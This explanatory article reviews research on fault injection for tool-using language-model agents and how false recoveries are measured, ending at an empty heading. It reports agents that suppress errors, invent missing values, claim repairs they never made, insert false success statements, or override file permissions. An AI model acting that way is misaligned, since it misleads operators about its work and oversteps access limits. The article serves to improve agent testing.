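# Testing whether software agents really recover from injected faults

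## What recovery from an injected fault is, and how it can be faked

Fault injection means making part of a computer system fail on purpose to see how the rest responds. Developers now use it on tool-using agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools such as files, databases, web services, and shells (the programs that run typed commands). The tester makes one tool fail at a chosen point in a task, lets the agent continue, and then checks whether the task still reached the correct result. If the fault took effect and the result is still correct, the agent has recovered. But an agent can also hide the error, make up the missing result, or describe a repair it never made, and a poorly designed test will count all of these as recoveries.

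### How an agent calls a tool

A language model only produces text, so it needs a second program, the harness, to act on anything. The harness gives the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model writes a call, such as a database query. The harness runs the query and returns the result as text, and the model then writes either another call or a final answer. Apart from its training and the request, the model can learn about the task only from the text the harness gives it.

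A run's trajectory is the ordered record of its messages, tool calls and tool results. The environment state is what the files, databases and services actually contain, whatever the agent says about them. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends its run by saying it has booked a flight. The outcome of the test is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide also notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together, so odd behaviour may come from either.

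### Putting the fault in

Engineers have long injected faults into computers to make them dependable. Operators of online services adopted the practice as chaos engineering, using programs such as Chaos Monkey to deliberately disrupt a cloud service's machines and network links. These tests measured whether a system recovered but not whether it noticed the fault, because conventional software has no awareness to measure, as Kraishan (2026) remarks in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. An agent's output also describes the situation as the agent understands it, so a tester can compare that description with what happened.

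The injector usually sits between the agent and the tool. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) adds a thin layer only where the model's chosen action becomes a call to the tool's code, leaving the agent's loop, prompts and memory unchanged. *Chaos Testing*, the manual for Strands Agents' agent-testing kit, distinguishes two kinds of fault. When a call matches the target, the injector can cancel it and return an error, or let the tool run and corrupt the response. If the tool writes data, a cancelled call leaves the database untouched, but a call with a corrupted response has already gone through, so an agent that repeats it may enter the same order twice.

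A tester can also cause a real fault. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) removed the permissions from a file before the run, so the operating system itself produced the error.

A loud fault returns an explicit error, such as a timeout or a permission denial. A quiet fault returns a well-formed result with wrong or missing content and no error, so the agent has to infer the fault from the content. Kraishan's quiet fault changed a number by 20 to 60 percent, dropped an element from a list or replaced a field, without changing the type or shape of the result.

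Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault may clear on retry, but a persistent fault stays, so the agent needs another route. In AgentChaos, a fault-injection library that intercepts traffic between an agent and its language model but not between the agent and its tools, a fault that strikes once resembles a network glitch, and one that strikes every call resembles an expired access key. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, each retry of a transient fault had a 50% chance of success, so an agent that retries up to three times would have an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of getting through. Retrying did not help against their persistent faults.

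The tester needs to compare the run containing the fault with a clean run, in which the same agent does the same task without the fault, because agents make many errors anyway. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested seven older models on simulated calendar, weather and medical tools, and replaced one argument of the first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. The error rate was 74.5% with the injection, but it was already 52.4% in the clean runs.

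A single clean run is an imprecise standard for judging recovery, though. Kraishan counted an agent as recovered when the environment ended in the same state as in the same model's clean run. But Kraishan also found that two clean runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, because the models choose their words partly at random. When a faulted run ends differently, the fault may not be the cause.

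### Four false recoveries

Suppose an agent must report a customer's credit limit, which is listed in a company database as 5,000 dollars. The tester injects a loud, persistent fault, so that every query to the database, including those from scripts the agent writes, returns the error "database is locked". The agent's folder also holds an export of the customer table from the same morning, which the agent is allowed to use. In a real recovery, the agent queries the database, gets the error, opens the export and reports 5,000 dollars, ideally saying where the figure came from.

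If the agent instead opens the export first, it finds the limit, reports 5,000 dollars and never queries the database. The answer is right and the agent did nothing wrong, but the run contains no recovery. An injected fault takes effect only when the agent makes the call it targets, and here the agent never made that call.

In some trials, the injected fault never affects the agent. Kaynar and colleagues ran 2,100 trials with a fault set up, and in 118 of them the agent never made the targeted call. In another 84, a fault meant to truncate a result fired but changed nothing, for instance because the result had only one row. They kept all of these runs in their figures. Kraishan chose the target of two fault types from each task's reference solution so that the agent would be likely to call it, but the two faults still fired in only 71% and 74% of their trials. Kraishan excluded the unfired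 trials from the analysis. Iannillo made tools hang forever during small problems such as splitting a restaurant bill. In 15 of 45 such runs, the agent reached a correct answer, each time by working the problem out without calling the blocked tool.

Random injection has the same weakness. Lewandowska's workshop paper *Beyond Success Rate* gives every tool call a fixed probability δ of failing, so a run with n calls meets no fault with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ. At δ = 0.3, the rate in the paper's main comparison, an agent that makes three calls avoids faults in about 34% of runs, and an agent that makes one call avoids them in 70%. An agent's success rate therefore looks more robust when it uses its tools less. Gurram reports an extreme case. In an earlier version of the analysis, Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, appeared to reject 95% of the injected errors, but it had executed no tool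 in 165 of its 175 injected runs.

Automatic scoring can let such runs through. Under Strands Agents' *Recovery Strategy Evaluator* a run without any tool failure gets a neutral score of 0.5, and 0.5 is also the pass mark, so a test suite whose faults never fire could pass in full. (The makers of Strands Agents do tell developers to read the stated reason behind each score, since a 0.5 can mean either thing.)

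In exception suppression, by contrast, the fault does fire. A program signals a failed operation by raising an exception, which stops the program unless some part of its code catches it. Suppose the agent writes a script to fetch the record. The query fails, and the script catches the exception, substitutes an empty record with a limit of 0 and continues to the end. It exits with code zero, which by convention means success, and the agent reports that it has processed the customer. Whoever reads that limit downstream cannot tell that it stands for a locked database and not for a customer without credit. This is suppression because the script carries on as if the query had worked. A script that caught the same exception and then opened the export would have recovered.

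The agent can also invent the missing value. It reads the error, makes no further call and reports a limit of 2,500 dollars, a figure that no tool returned. Kaynar and colleagues use "fabrication" for answers with wrong or unsupported values, and found it in 6 to 26% of faulted runs, depending on the model. Checking against an answer key would show that 2,500 is wrong, but it would not detect a lucky guess. If most of the company's customers have a limit of 5,000 dollars, an agent that knows this can report that figure and be marked correct without having read this customer's limit.

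Finally, the agent may log a repair it never made. Suppose the user's request includes an old e-mail mentioning a limit of 3,000 dollars. The agent hits the error, takes the figure from the e-mail and writes that it cleared the lock, ran the query again and recovered the record. The trajectory contains only one query, which failed. The agent invented its actions, but a check for invented numbers would pass the log because the figure does appear in the run. The false claim of a repair may also do more harm than the wrong figure, because an operator who believes the lock is gone will leave it in place for the next job.

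Gurram's experiment shows one way an agent's account of an action can be false even when the agent isn't covering anything up. The commercial models executed no tool in 469 of the injected runs. In 462 of these, the model wrote a tool call and, in the same response, a final answer describing the call's supposed result. The harness was built to accept the final answer and stop, so the call never ran. Gurram therefore attributes much of the problem to the harness. The same study counts an answer as fabricated if it claims a successful write when no write succeeded.

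### Why the usual signs settle nothing

All of these runs can end with the agent saying that it has retrieved the customer's record. Developers can also generate such a claim automatically to test whether their evaluators detect that it is false. Strands Agents includes an effect that inserts a confident statement of success before the model's last message, even though a tool call has timed out.

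A zero exit code is hardly better evidence of recovery. It means that a program ended without signalling an error, but a script that suppresses its errors ends the same way, and an agent that invents a value may not have run a program at all. A line reading "recovered" is also unreliable, because the agent or its script wrote it, and a script can print the word from the same code that discards the error. The absence of such a line does not show that recovery failed. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a study that corrupted one important tool result in each of 3,175 runs, found that agents often recovered, usually without mentioning it.

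Researchers disagree on how strict the standard for recovery should be. Lewandowska credits a recovery if, for example, the agent correctly identifies the fault and takes a plausible next step. By that standard, an agent that reads "database is locked" and retries its query has recovered, even if the retry fails. Verified recovery is stricter. It requires that the fault fired and that independent evidence shows the task still reached its correct result. In the customer example, the tester needs the injector's own record that it returned the error, the true credit limit to compare with the answer, and a trace of the agent opening the export, preferably in a log that neither the agent nor its harness can write to. The injector's record shows whether the fault fired. Comparing the answer with the true limit exposes the suppressed error and most invented values, and the file-access trace exposes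 a lucky guess or an imaginary repair.

### When failing is the right result

Without the export, the agent has no legitimate way to get the credit limit, because the database stays locked however often it tries. The best it can do is say that it could not read the record, give the error as the reason and name no figure. This is an honest failure, a run in which the agent does not complete the task and either says so or gives no result. Kaynar and colleagues argue for it on practical grounds, since whoever comes next can work with a report that the data are unavailable, whereas a made-up figure passes as an answer.

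An agent that gives up silently is honest only in a limited sense. Kaynar and colleagues put it in the same category as an agent that explains the problem, but Strands Agents' *Failure Communication Evaluator* distinguishes the two and reserves its top score for an agent that explains what failed and why and offers alternatives the user can act on. How good an honest failure is also depends on whether the agent had another route. Kaynar and colleagues designed one into each of their 30 tasks, so an honest failure there is safe but worse than recovery, as it would be in the customer example if the export were in place.

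Scorers who expect every task to end in success can mistake a correct refusal for a failure. In a sample of Gurram's runs, human annotators marked four such refusals as errors. The agents had declined to book an occupied calendar slot or to cancel an event that did not exist, but the reference answers were written as if the action had taken place.

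## Separating noticing a fault from recovering from it

A test that scores only task success gives the same mark to an agent that never noticed the fault and one that noticed it but found no way around it, although a developer would have to fix different things in each case. Kraishan therefore scored separately whether the agent treated the faulty result as a problem, whether it changed its next action, whether the task ended as it would have without the fault, and whether the agent kept going back to the same tool. The study covered 1,920 trials of six models on 24 tasks.

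### The injection layer

The tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark for models that call functions. In the part Kraishan used, a user makes a series of requests and the agent carries them out in small simulated services, such as a file system, a trading account or a travel agency. Each service is a Python program that keeps its own state and runs on the tester's computer, so Kraishan could put a layer between it and the agent and choose which call would fail. Kraishan drew the 24 tasks at random from 312 suitable ones, balancing them across the services, and fixed the selection before running any trial.

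The layer can produce three faults that return an error and one that doesn't. For a timeout, it returns a timeout error. For a missing tool, it removes a function from the list and reports it as unavailable. For schema drift, it rejects a call because of an unknown argument, as if an update had renamed a parameter. In silent corruption, the call succeeds and the layer changes only the value the agent gets back, so the service is in the same state as after an undisturbed call.

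Each fault fires once, on the first eligible call at or after step ⌊T/2⌋, where T is the number of user turns. Most faults came early because a task usually takes more calls than turns. The median fault occurred at step 3, while the median reference solution has seven calls. Later calls work normally, so that the agent always has a chance to recover. For the missing tool, this is hard to reconcile with Kraishan's remark that no retry can undo the loss. If the function does come back after one failure, an agent that believes the error message gives up a tool it could still use.

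Before collecting data, Kraishan ran a self-test of the layer on every task. It checked that clean runs contain no faults, that each fault fires exactly once and not before its step, that corruption changes a value without changing its type or the state of the service, and that the same inputs always produce the same fault. A layer that fired twice, or damaged the service while corrupting a value, would make the agent look worse than it was.

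### Trials in which the fault never fired

Timeouts and corruption can affect any call, and they fired in 99% and 97% of their trials, respectively. The missing tool and schema drift fire only on a call to one particular function, and they account for 211 of the 226 trials in which no fault fired. Kraishan excluded all 226 because they were fault-free runs mislabeled as fault trials.

Including trials in which the fault never fired would have overstated how well the agents performed under faults. The missing-tool fault never fired in 111 of its 384 trials. In the other 273, the agent reached the expected end state 39.9% of the time. If agents had reached it in those 111 trials as often as in clean runs (63.3%), the combined rate would have been about 47%, understating the fault's effect.

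Excluding trials in which the fault never fired also causes a problem, because the agent's own choices then determine which trials are compared. An agent that solves a task by an unusual route that misses the fault drops out of the comparison for that task. In one experiment in *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) avoid this by comparing all the runs they assigned to each condition, whatever happened in them, an approach medical researchers call intention to treat. This keeps the groups comparable, but every unfired fault dilutes the measured effect. A tester whose injector logs each injection can report the effect both for all runs and for only those in which the fault fired. Panthi and Abdelfattah kept such a log, and they discarded an earlier run of the experiment after an audit found that its faults were placed imprecisely.

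Without a log of injected faults, the tester may not know which trials to exclude. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) replayed recorded tool calls and tried to lose or delay the tool's response after the action had taken effect. Xu ran 500 trials on each of two operating systems, but had no receipts to confirm that the fault had occurred, so marked every trial as unknown rather than passed or failed. Xu then ran a supplement in which the injector issued receipts, and on Linux these confirmed the fault in all 500 trials. The injector in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) also writes each fault's type and location to a separate record when the fault fires.

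### Comparing each model with its own clean runs

Kraishan scores recovery by looking at the state of the simulated services when a trial ends. Let Sₐ be the public fields of that state, such as an account balance or the contents of a folder, and let Sᵣ be the same fields at the end of a reference run. State agreement is the share of the reference fields that the trial reproduces:

A(Sₐ, Sᵣ) = |{f ∈ Sᵣ : Sₐ[f] = Sᵣ[f]}| / |Sᵣ|

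A trial that matches four of five fields has an agreement of 0.8. The recovery score is stricter, since it requires every field to match:

recovered = 1 if A(Sₐ, S_c) = 1, and 0 otherwise

Here S_c is the end state that the same model reached on the same task with no fault. Using the model's own fault-free run controls for its general competence. If Kraishan had used the benchmark's reference solution instead, a model that cannot do a task even when every tool works would count as failing to recover from the fault.

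Two clean runs end in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a tester should compare the fault trials with that figure, not with 100%. The table gives Kraishan's results for each condition.

| Condition | Treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a clean run | Same tool three or more times in a row | Extra calls | Stopped at the 15-call limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | not defined | 0.01 | 23.2% |
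| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.53 | 24.8% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.47 | 29.3% |
| Schema drift | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.85 | 31.7% |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.56 | 25.9% |

About 40% of runs with a timeout ended differently, but so did 37% of runs with no fault. The timeout therefore accounts for less than four points, which Kraishan could not distinguish from chance. The same is true of schema drift and corruption. Only the missing tool clearly lowered agreement, by 23 points. A quarter of the timeout trials reached the call limit, but so did nearly a quarter of the clean trials, so the timeout doesn't explain most of those cases either.

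Timeouts may still have an effect that went undetected. A rough calculation that treats the trials as independent puts the true effect between a loss of 11 points and a gain of 3. Selection seems unlikely to explain the 23-point difference for the missing tool. That fault fired only for agents that took the expected route, but schema drift targets functions in the same way and fired about as often, and agreement under schema drift stayed at 59.2%.

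Raw recovery rates also distort comparisons between models. In the fault trials that Kraishan matched between sibling models, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, recovered in 68.3% and DeepSeek-V3 in 42.1%. But two clean runs agree 84.4% of the time for Haiku and only 41.7% for DeepSeek-V3. Compared with these baselines, faults seem to have lowered Haiku's rate by about 16 points and DeepSeek-V3's not at all. This measure can hardly detect damage when a model's clean runs disagree more often than not, so the result doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3 is more robust. The baselines are also imprecise. Each task had two clean runs, and DeepSeek-V3's 41.7% means that they matched on 10 of 24 tasks.

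Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it should always choose the likeliest next word, would not solve this. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 runs on a set of programming tasks. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run of the benchmark was used, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text. A tester who wants to detect a loss of a few points therefore needs several runs of each task without the fault and as many with it.

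### What the agents noticed

Kraishan used another language model to judge whether the agent noticed the fault, based on the tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next. Kraishan did not tell the judge whether the trial contained a fault. The judge also assessed a result from the middle of each clean run, to measure how often agents report problems when nothing is wrong.

Agents treated 91.3% of loud faults and 58.8% of corrupted values as problems. The rates for the three kinds of loud fault were within a percentage point of each other. These faults call for different responses, but all of them produce an error message. Kraishan concludes that agents react more to the error message than to the content of a result. To catch a corrupted value, an agent has to compare it with other information, for example by checking a fuel reading against the size of the tank.

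The 58.8% figure probably overstates how often agents noticed corrupted values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of clean runs whose call had succeeded. If agents report a problem with 26.8% of results regardless of content, and notice real corruption independently of that, then they actually noticed about 44% of the corrupted values, since (0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) ≈ 0.44. The same correction gives 88% for loud faults. The baseline is an imperfect match because the judge read clean runs at their midpoint, while most faults fired earlier.

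The judge's labels limit what Kraishan can conclude. The original plan had three labels, for agents that did not react, agents that acknowledged the problem, and agents that noticed something odd but explained it away. Kraishan labelled 100 trials by hand to check the judge. Such agreement is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With three labels, it was only 0.47. In 19 of the 32 disagreements, Kraishan saw an acknowledgement where the judge saw the agent explaining the problem away. Merging those two labels removed these 19 disagreements. With the resulting yes-or-no label, Kraishan and the judge agreed on 85.9% of the 92 trials both had coded, with a kappa of 0.69, so Kraishan used that label throughout.

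That was the right choice for the main comparison, but it loses a distinction that matters for false recovery. An agent that sees an impossible fuel reading and tells the user now counts as having noticed the fault, and so does one that sees it and invents a reason why it is fine. The label also depends on what the agent wrote. An agent that spots a bad value and fetches it again without saying why counts as having missed it, and *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* found that agents often recover without mentioning the fault.

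In the raw figures, agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed the fault and 55.7% of the others. But corruption is the fault agents miss most, and it seldom changes the end state, so most of the unnoticed faults did little damage by that measure. When Kraishan compared trials with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were 1.5 times as high if the agent had noticed. Comparing within the same model as well reduced this to 1.3 times, which could be chance. Part of the link may be that some models are better at both noticing faults and recovering from them.

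### Doing something different

Kraishan counts an agent as replanning if its first call after the fault differs from the failed one, in the tool or in the arguments. This is easy to measure, but replanning in this sense isn't always good behaviour. Repeating the same call is often the right response to a timeout, yet it counts as not replanning. An agent that doesn't notice a corrupted value and moves on to the next step of the task counts as having replanned.

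Repetition means calling the same tool three or more times in a row after the fault. This happened in 12.5% to 22.2% of fault trials, but the agent repeated the same call with the same arguments in fewer than 2%, so these were mostly attempts to get the call right rather than loops. Kraishan did not define repetition for clean runs. Some tasks may need the same function several times anyway, for instance to move several files, so the figures don't measure how much of the repetition the fault caused.

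These weaknesses affect the comparison between reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, and instruct models from the same family, which answer directly. Kraishan tested one pair from each of Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, giving both models in a pair the same task with the same fault. Over 450 matched pairs of trials, the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and replanned 10.4 points more often. They recovered 2.4 points less often, a difference well within chance.

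Kraishan suggests that the extra thinking helps a model come up with another action more than it helps it check a result. But carrying on unaware counts as replanning, so a model could appear to replan more simply because it notices less. A model might also recognize a wrong value in its reasoning but not mention it in its reply. The result rests mainly on the Qwen family, whose reasoning model noticed 16.6 points fewer faults than its sibling. The difference for Claude disappeared in one of Kraishan's analyses, and the one for DeepSeek was not significant. The figures therefore give no reason to expect a reasoning model to be safer under faults, but they are only weak evidence that it is worse.

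In a further 480 trials, Kraishan also instructed the two Claude models to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. This made no measurable difference; detection of corrupted values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Sun and colleagues had found in *Tools Fail* (2024) that a short warning helped models spot a faulty calculator's wrong answers, but Kraishan points out that those models only had to judge one result on request, not notice an error in the middle of a longer task.

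### How other benchmarks define recovery

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tests agents that book meetings and flights, handle support tickets and process orders. Each tool call has a fixed chance of failing, 17.5% in the main setting. A program then judges whether the task succeeded by checking a few relevant fields, for example whether the reservation is confirmed and in the right passenger's name. This avoids much of Kraishan's noise, because two runs can differ in wording and both pass, but someone has to write down the correct outcome of every task.

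Gupta's simpler agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%). A more elaborate one that also reflects on its failures recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). Gupta takes this as a sign that simpler agents cope better, but with so few faults the gap could easily be chance. The recovery counts also leave out faults that returned no explicit error, because Gupta didn't count them as encountered. In a further test with one kind of fault at a time, agents passed 98.75% of runs with timeouts and 93.75% with rate limits, the errors a service returns when it gets too many requests. With 80 runs for each kind of fault, that is a difference of four runs. These pass rates also include many runs in which no fault was injected. Scheduling tasks took about two calls, so with a 17.5% chance of a fault on each call, about two-thirds of those runs would meet no fault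 (0.825² ≈ 0.68).

ToolMaze, the benchmark of Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, takes more care that the fault fires. When a task can be solved with any of several equivalent tools, the fault waits for whichever one the agent calls first and attaches itself to that. Its 400 tasks use simulated tools, and each runs once without a fault and once with each combination of explicit or implicit and transient or permanent faults. (Explicit and implicit correspond to loud and quiet.) The recovery rate counts only runs in which the agent met the fault:

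recovery rate = runs that met the fault and recovered / runs that met the fault

An agent recovers here by retrying after a transient fault, switching to another path, or stopping when no path is left. Kraishan's score gives no credit for stopping. An agent that loses a tool, reports that it cannot finish and stops will end in a different state from its clean run, so it gets zero, the same score as an agent that makes something up. ToolMaze's separate measure of wasted calls averages over all runs, including those that never met the fault, which it counts as zero.

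When their instructions warned of possible failures, the nine models recovered on average from 81% of explicit transient faults but only 28% of implicit ones. For permanent faults, the rates were 38% and 18%. Averaged across transient and permanent faults, recovery was 37 points lower when the fault was implicit. The effect on task completion could be even larger. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks with no faults, 49% with explicit transient faults and under 6% with implicit transient faults.

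In Kraishan's trials, by contrast, corruption barely changed the end state. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks and the scoring. ToolMaze's task generator had to make sure, at least for the simplest tasks, that a later step or the final result used each step's output, so a bad value spreads. To succeed, the agent has to fetch the value again or find another source. In Kraishan's tasks, an agent can accept a wrong value and still end in the right state if it never writes that value anywhere.

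The warning helped much more than Kraishan's extra line had. With it, Sonnet's success rate on implicit transient faults rose from about 6% to 28%, and that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 7% to 43%. The warning was also far more specific. It told the agent that tools might return unexpected data, to check for missing fields, implausible values and wrong types, and to stop and report if a step proved impossible. ToolMaze's bad results are also often easier to spot. They include physically impossible values and answers to a different question, whereas Kraishan's layer might change a price by 30%, which an agent cannot catch by looking at the price alone.

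Panthi and Abdelfattah used ToolMaze to test whether noticing a fault is enough for an agent to recover from it. They wrote a monitor that learns rules from clean runs, for example that a certain number is always positive, and attaches a note to any result that breaks one. The note names the broken rule and lists other tools the agent could use. On 80 of the harder tasks with implicit faults, completion across four models rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. In separate trials, the gain vanished when they removed the list of tools but kept the warning, and returned when they restored the list. On these tasks, warning agents that a value was wrong evidently did not help unless the note also told them which other tools they could use.

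Recovery can also improve while success stays almost the same. In *ToolMisuseBench*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) ran simple rule-based programs instead of language models. On tasks with timeouts, a program without repair rules scored zero for recovery but completed 49.9% of tasks. Adding repair rules raised the recovery score to 50.2%, but task completion rose only to 50.2%. A tester who reported only recovery would therefore report a large improvement when users would see almost no change in completed tasks.

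### What an end state leaves out

An end state does not record how often something happened. In Xu's supplement, the simulated service updated a support ticket but its response was lost or late, so a basic runtime with no protection against repeats sent the request again. In all 17 such trials of each disruption, the service carried out the update more than once. Updating a ticket twice with the same content can leave it looking the same as one update would, so comparing end states might not reveal the repeat, whereas a repeated payment would show up in the balance. Xu found the repeated updates by having the service log every operation.

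The end state also leaves out what the agent told the user. If a user asks for a share price and the layer returns a corrupted one, the agent can pass on the wrong price without changing anything in the trading account. Every field then matches the clean run, and Kraishan's formula counts the trial as a recovery. Kraishan acknowledges this, and warns against being reassured by the 60.4% agreement under corruption when agents missed the fault in 41% of those trials. To catch the wrong price, a tester has to compare the agent's answer with the true one.

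## Invented answers after a tool returns incomplete data

Kraishan's comparison of end states could not catch an agent that passed on a wrong share price. Kaynar and colleagues gave agents questions with known answers, so they could check the agents' reports. Of 2,100 runs with a fault set up, 17.3% ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. Results with part of their data missing were the most misleading fault and led to a wrong answer in 38.3% of runs.

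### A testbed with real files and databases

The testbed, RetryRealistic, gives the agent eight tools that work on real files, SQLite databases (which are also ordinary files), a small local web server and a shell that accepts a limited set of commands. The real file system matters most for the permission fault. A simulated file reader can return "permission denied" while the shell still opens the same file, but when the operating system denies access, it does so for every tool. The agent could also repair the fault by changing the permissions back.

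Each of the 30 tasks takes several steps. The nine types of fault have fixed rules for how long each lasts. Timeouts, overloaded services and locked databases are transient, while permission denials and rejected logins are persistent. When a file is missing, the agent should list the folder to find the right name. After a malformed or truncated result, Kaynar and colleagues recommend retrying once and then treating the data as unavailable.

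The tests covered a DeepSeek reasoning model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and two of Meta's Llama models, including the small Llama-3.1-8B. Each model made 525 runs.

### Grading the answer instead of the behaviour

A run counts as correct if the agent gives the right answer, fabricated if it gives a wrong one, and an honest failure if it gives none. The fabricated category includes both an agent that invents a number and one that adds up half the rows of a table and reports the sum. The second agent has made nothing up, but its answer is still wrong and the user gets no warning.

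Agreement on these three grades was high, with a kappa of 0.91, but only 0.58 for types of behaviour. The grades are easier to assign because the answer can be compared with a true value, and it is usually clear whether the agent answered at all. Classifying behaviour requires judging why the agent did something, and the types overlap. For example, Kaynar and colleagues' list of failure patterns for their supervising program includes giving up too early and misreading the error. An agent that gets a permission error, concludes that the file is empty and stops has arguably done both.

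Other researchers have had similar trouble. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a language model read agents' runs and chose among 12 types of failure. Its agreement with human labels on 182 runs was 0.51, measured by kappa, and the result depended heavily on wording. For agent timeout, one of the 12 types, kappa was 0.48 with a plain definition. With an elaborate rule about when to prefer that type, the model never chose it, so kappa was zero.

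Behaviour can be classified reliably if the categories refer to something visible. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two raters sorted 30 mistaken verdicts by language-model judges into seven causes and agreed on 29 (kappa 0.957), which the paper attributes to definitions based on concrete, observable behaviour. By contrast, *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), which had language models label written reasoning, reports 0% agreement between two judges on a category for a single early error that spreads unnoticed. An agent that builds on truncated data makes a similar error, so a tester should not rely on a judge to spot it by reading the run. It is safer to compare the answer with the correct one and to count events such as repeated calls.

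### Results by model and by fault

Across 2,100 runs, agents answered correctly in 45.6%, fabricated an answer in 17.3% and failed honestly in 37.1%. DeepSeek did best, with 67.6% correct and 5.5% fabricated. Claude Haiku's share of correct answers works out to about 63%, and the two Llama models answered correctly in 33% and 18.9% of runs. The highest fabrication rate for any model was 25.9%.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how agents fail depends more on the fault than on the model. For fabrication, the evidence for this comes largely from truncated data, which accounts for 15% of the runs but about a third of the fabrications. The fabrication rate across all the other faults combined is 13.5%. Even DeepSeek, the strongest model, fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with truncated data, and those runs produced 22 of its 29 fabrications in the study.

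After permission denials, agents mostly admitted failure, but they fabricated answers in about 15% of runs. They very rarely answered correctly. DeepSeek recovered in 7 of 72 of these runs (9.7%), although every task was supposed to have another route. Either the agents could not find the other routes or the fault blocked some of them.

The normal setup blocked agents from changing a file's permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted that block, DeepSeek's recovery rate on the same tasks rose to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from zero to 4.2%. Whether an agent should make this repair depends on why the file was inaccessible. If an administrator had removed access on purpose, the agent would be overriding that decision, and a test that scores only the answer would still give it full credit.

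All these rates include the 202 runs in which the fault never fired or changed nothing. Leaving them out would raise the overall fabrication rate to at most 19.1%. It could also lower the share of correct answers from 45.6% to about 40%, if all 202 runs ended correctly.

The choice of denominator matters much more for truncated data. The fault fired in 307 of 324 runs but changed nothing in 84 of those, so the agent received incomplete data in 223. There were 124 fabrications, which is 38.3% of all runs. If they all came from the 223 runs with incomplete data, the rate was 56%. Some probably came from the other runs, since agents also make mistakes when their tools work, so the true rate is probably between the two figures.

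Simply dropping the 84 runs would still be wrong, because an agent can avoid the fault by writing a better query. An agent that needs a total can fetch every row and add them up, or it can query the database for the sum, which comes back as a single row that truncation cannot shorten. A tester should therefore report both rates, as with faults that never fire.

Kaynar and colleagues also made clean runs but do not report the results, so it is unclear how many of the weaker Llama model's failures were due to the faults.

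### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues attribute the fabrications to what they call silent ingestion. The agent accepts the faulty data as valid when it first sees them, neither retries nor mentions a problem, and builds its answer on them. An error message gives the agent nothing to build on, whereas a partial result stays available for later reasoning, as *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, also points out. The alternative explanation is that agents retry, fail again, accumulate misleading context and finally invent something.

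In a table of 1,535 runs, agents fabricated less often the more they retried a visibly failing call, which is the opposite of what should happen if pressure were the cause. They fabricated in 20.7% of runs with at most one retry, 11.9% with two, and 7.0% with three or more. Of the runs with three or more retries, 82.2% ended in honest failure.

This counts against the pressure explanation but is weaker evidence for silent ingestion than it looks. A truncated result never visibly fails, so every run with truncated data falls into the group with at most one retry, whatever the agent did. Without those runs, that group's rate drops from 20.7% to about 15%. Agents also stop retrying once a call succeeds, so the groups with more retries consist largely of runs in which the fault never cleared and the agent had no data to misuse.

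The second test is much better. Kaynar and colleagues changed only what the tool returned, keeping the tool, the injection point and the persistence of the fault the same. The agent received part of the data, a valid but empty result, or a message that the data were unavailable. Each of the four models ran 27 tasks three times, giving 324 runs for each type of response.

| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
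|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid, empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents made up answers more than twice as often when the tool returned partial data as when it returned a denial. Having some plausible data to work with misled them. The missing error message cannot be the whole reason, because the empty result contained no error either, and agents made up answers about as often with it as with a denial.

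The rate of honest failure hardly changed. Agents that received a denial gave more correct answers, presumably because they looked for another source. In this experiment, then, the partial result was harmful because it hid the need for a search that would often have succeeded.

The strength of the effect varied by model. DeepSeek fabricated answers in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in 37% and 33%. Silent ingestion explains DeepSeek's errors well, but the small Llama model evidently invents answers even when told plainly that there are no data.

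Two changes to the agents' instructions fit the same explanation. The first made them act without writing out their reasoning. The share of correct answers barely changed (45.6% before, 45.5% after), but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, so honest failures must have become rarer. Fabrication rose from 38% to 52% on truncated data and from 16% to 28% on malformed output. Writing out their reasoning seems to give agents a chance to note that a result looks incomplete. But fabrication rose under every fault, including those with a clear error message, so written reasoning must help with more than noticing bad data.

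The second change was a short instruction to report unavailable data and never to make up a value that no tool had returned. It reduced fabrication to 13.7% and barely reduced the number of correct answers. The fabrication rate fell from 15% to 6% under permission denials and from 13% to 7% under rejected logins. It did not improve on truncated data, where it went from 38% to 40%, because an agent that mistakes half a table for the whole table has no reason to report missing data.

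### Four checks on the final answer

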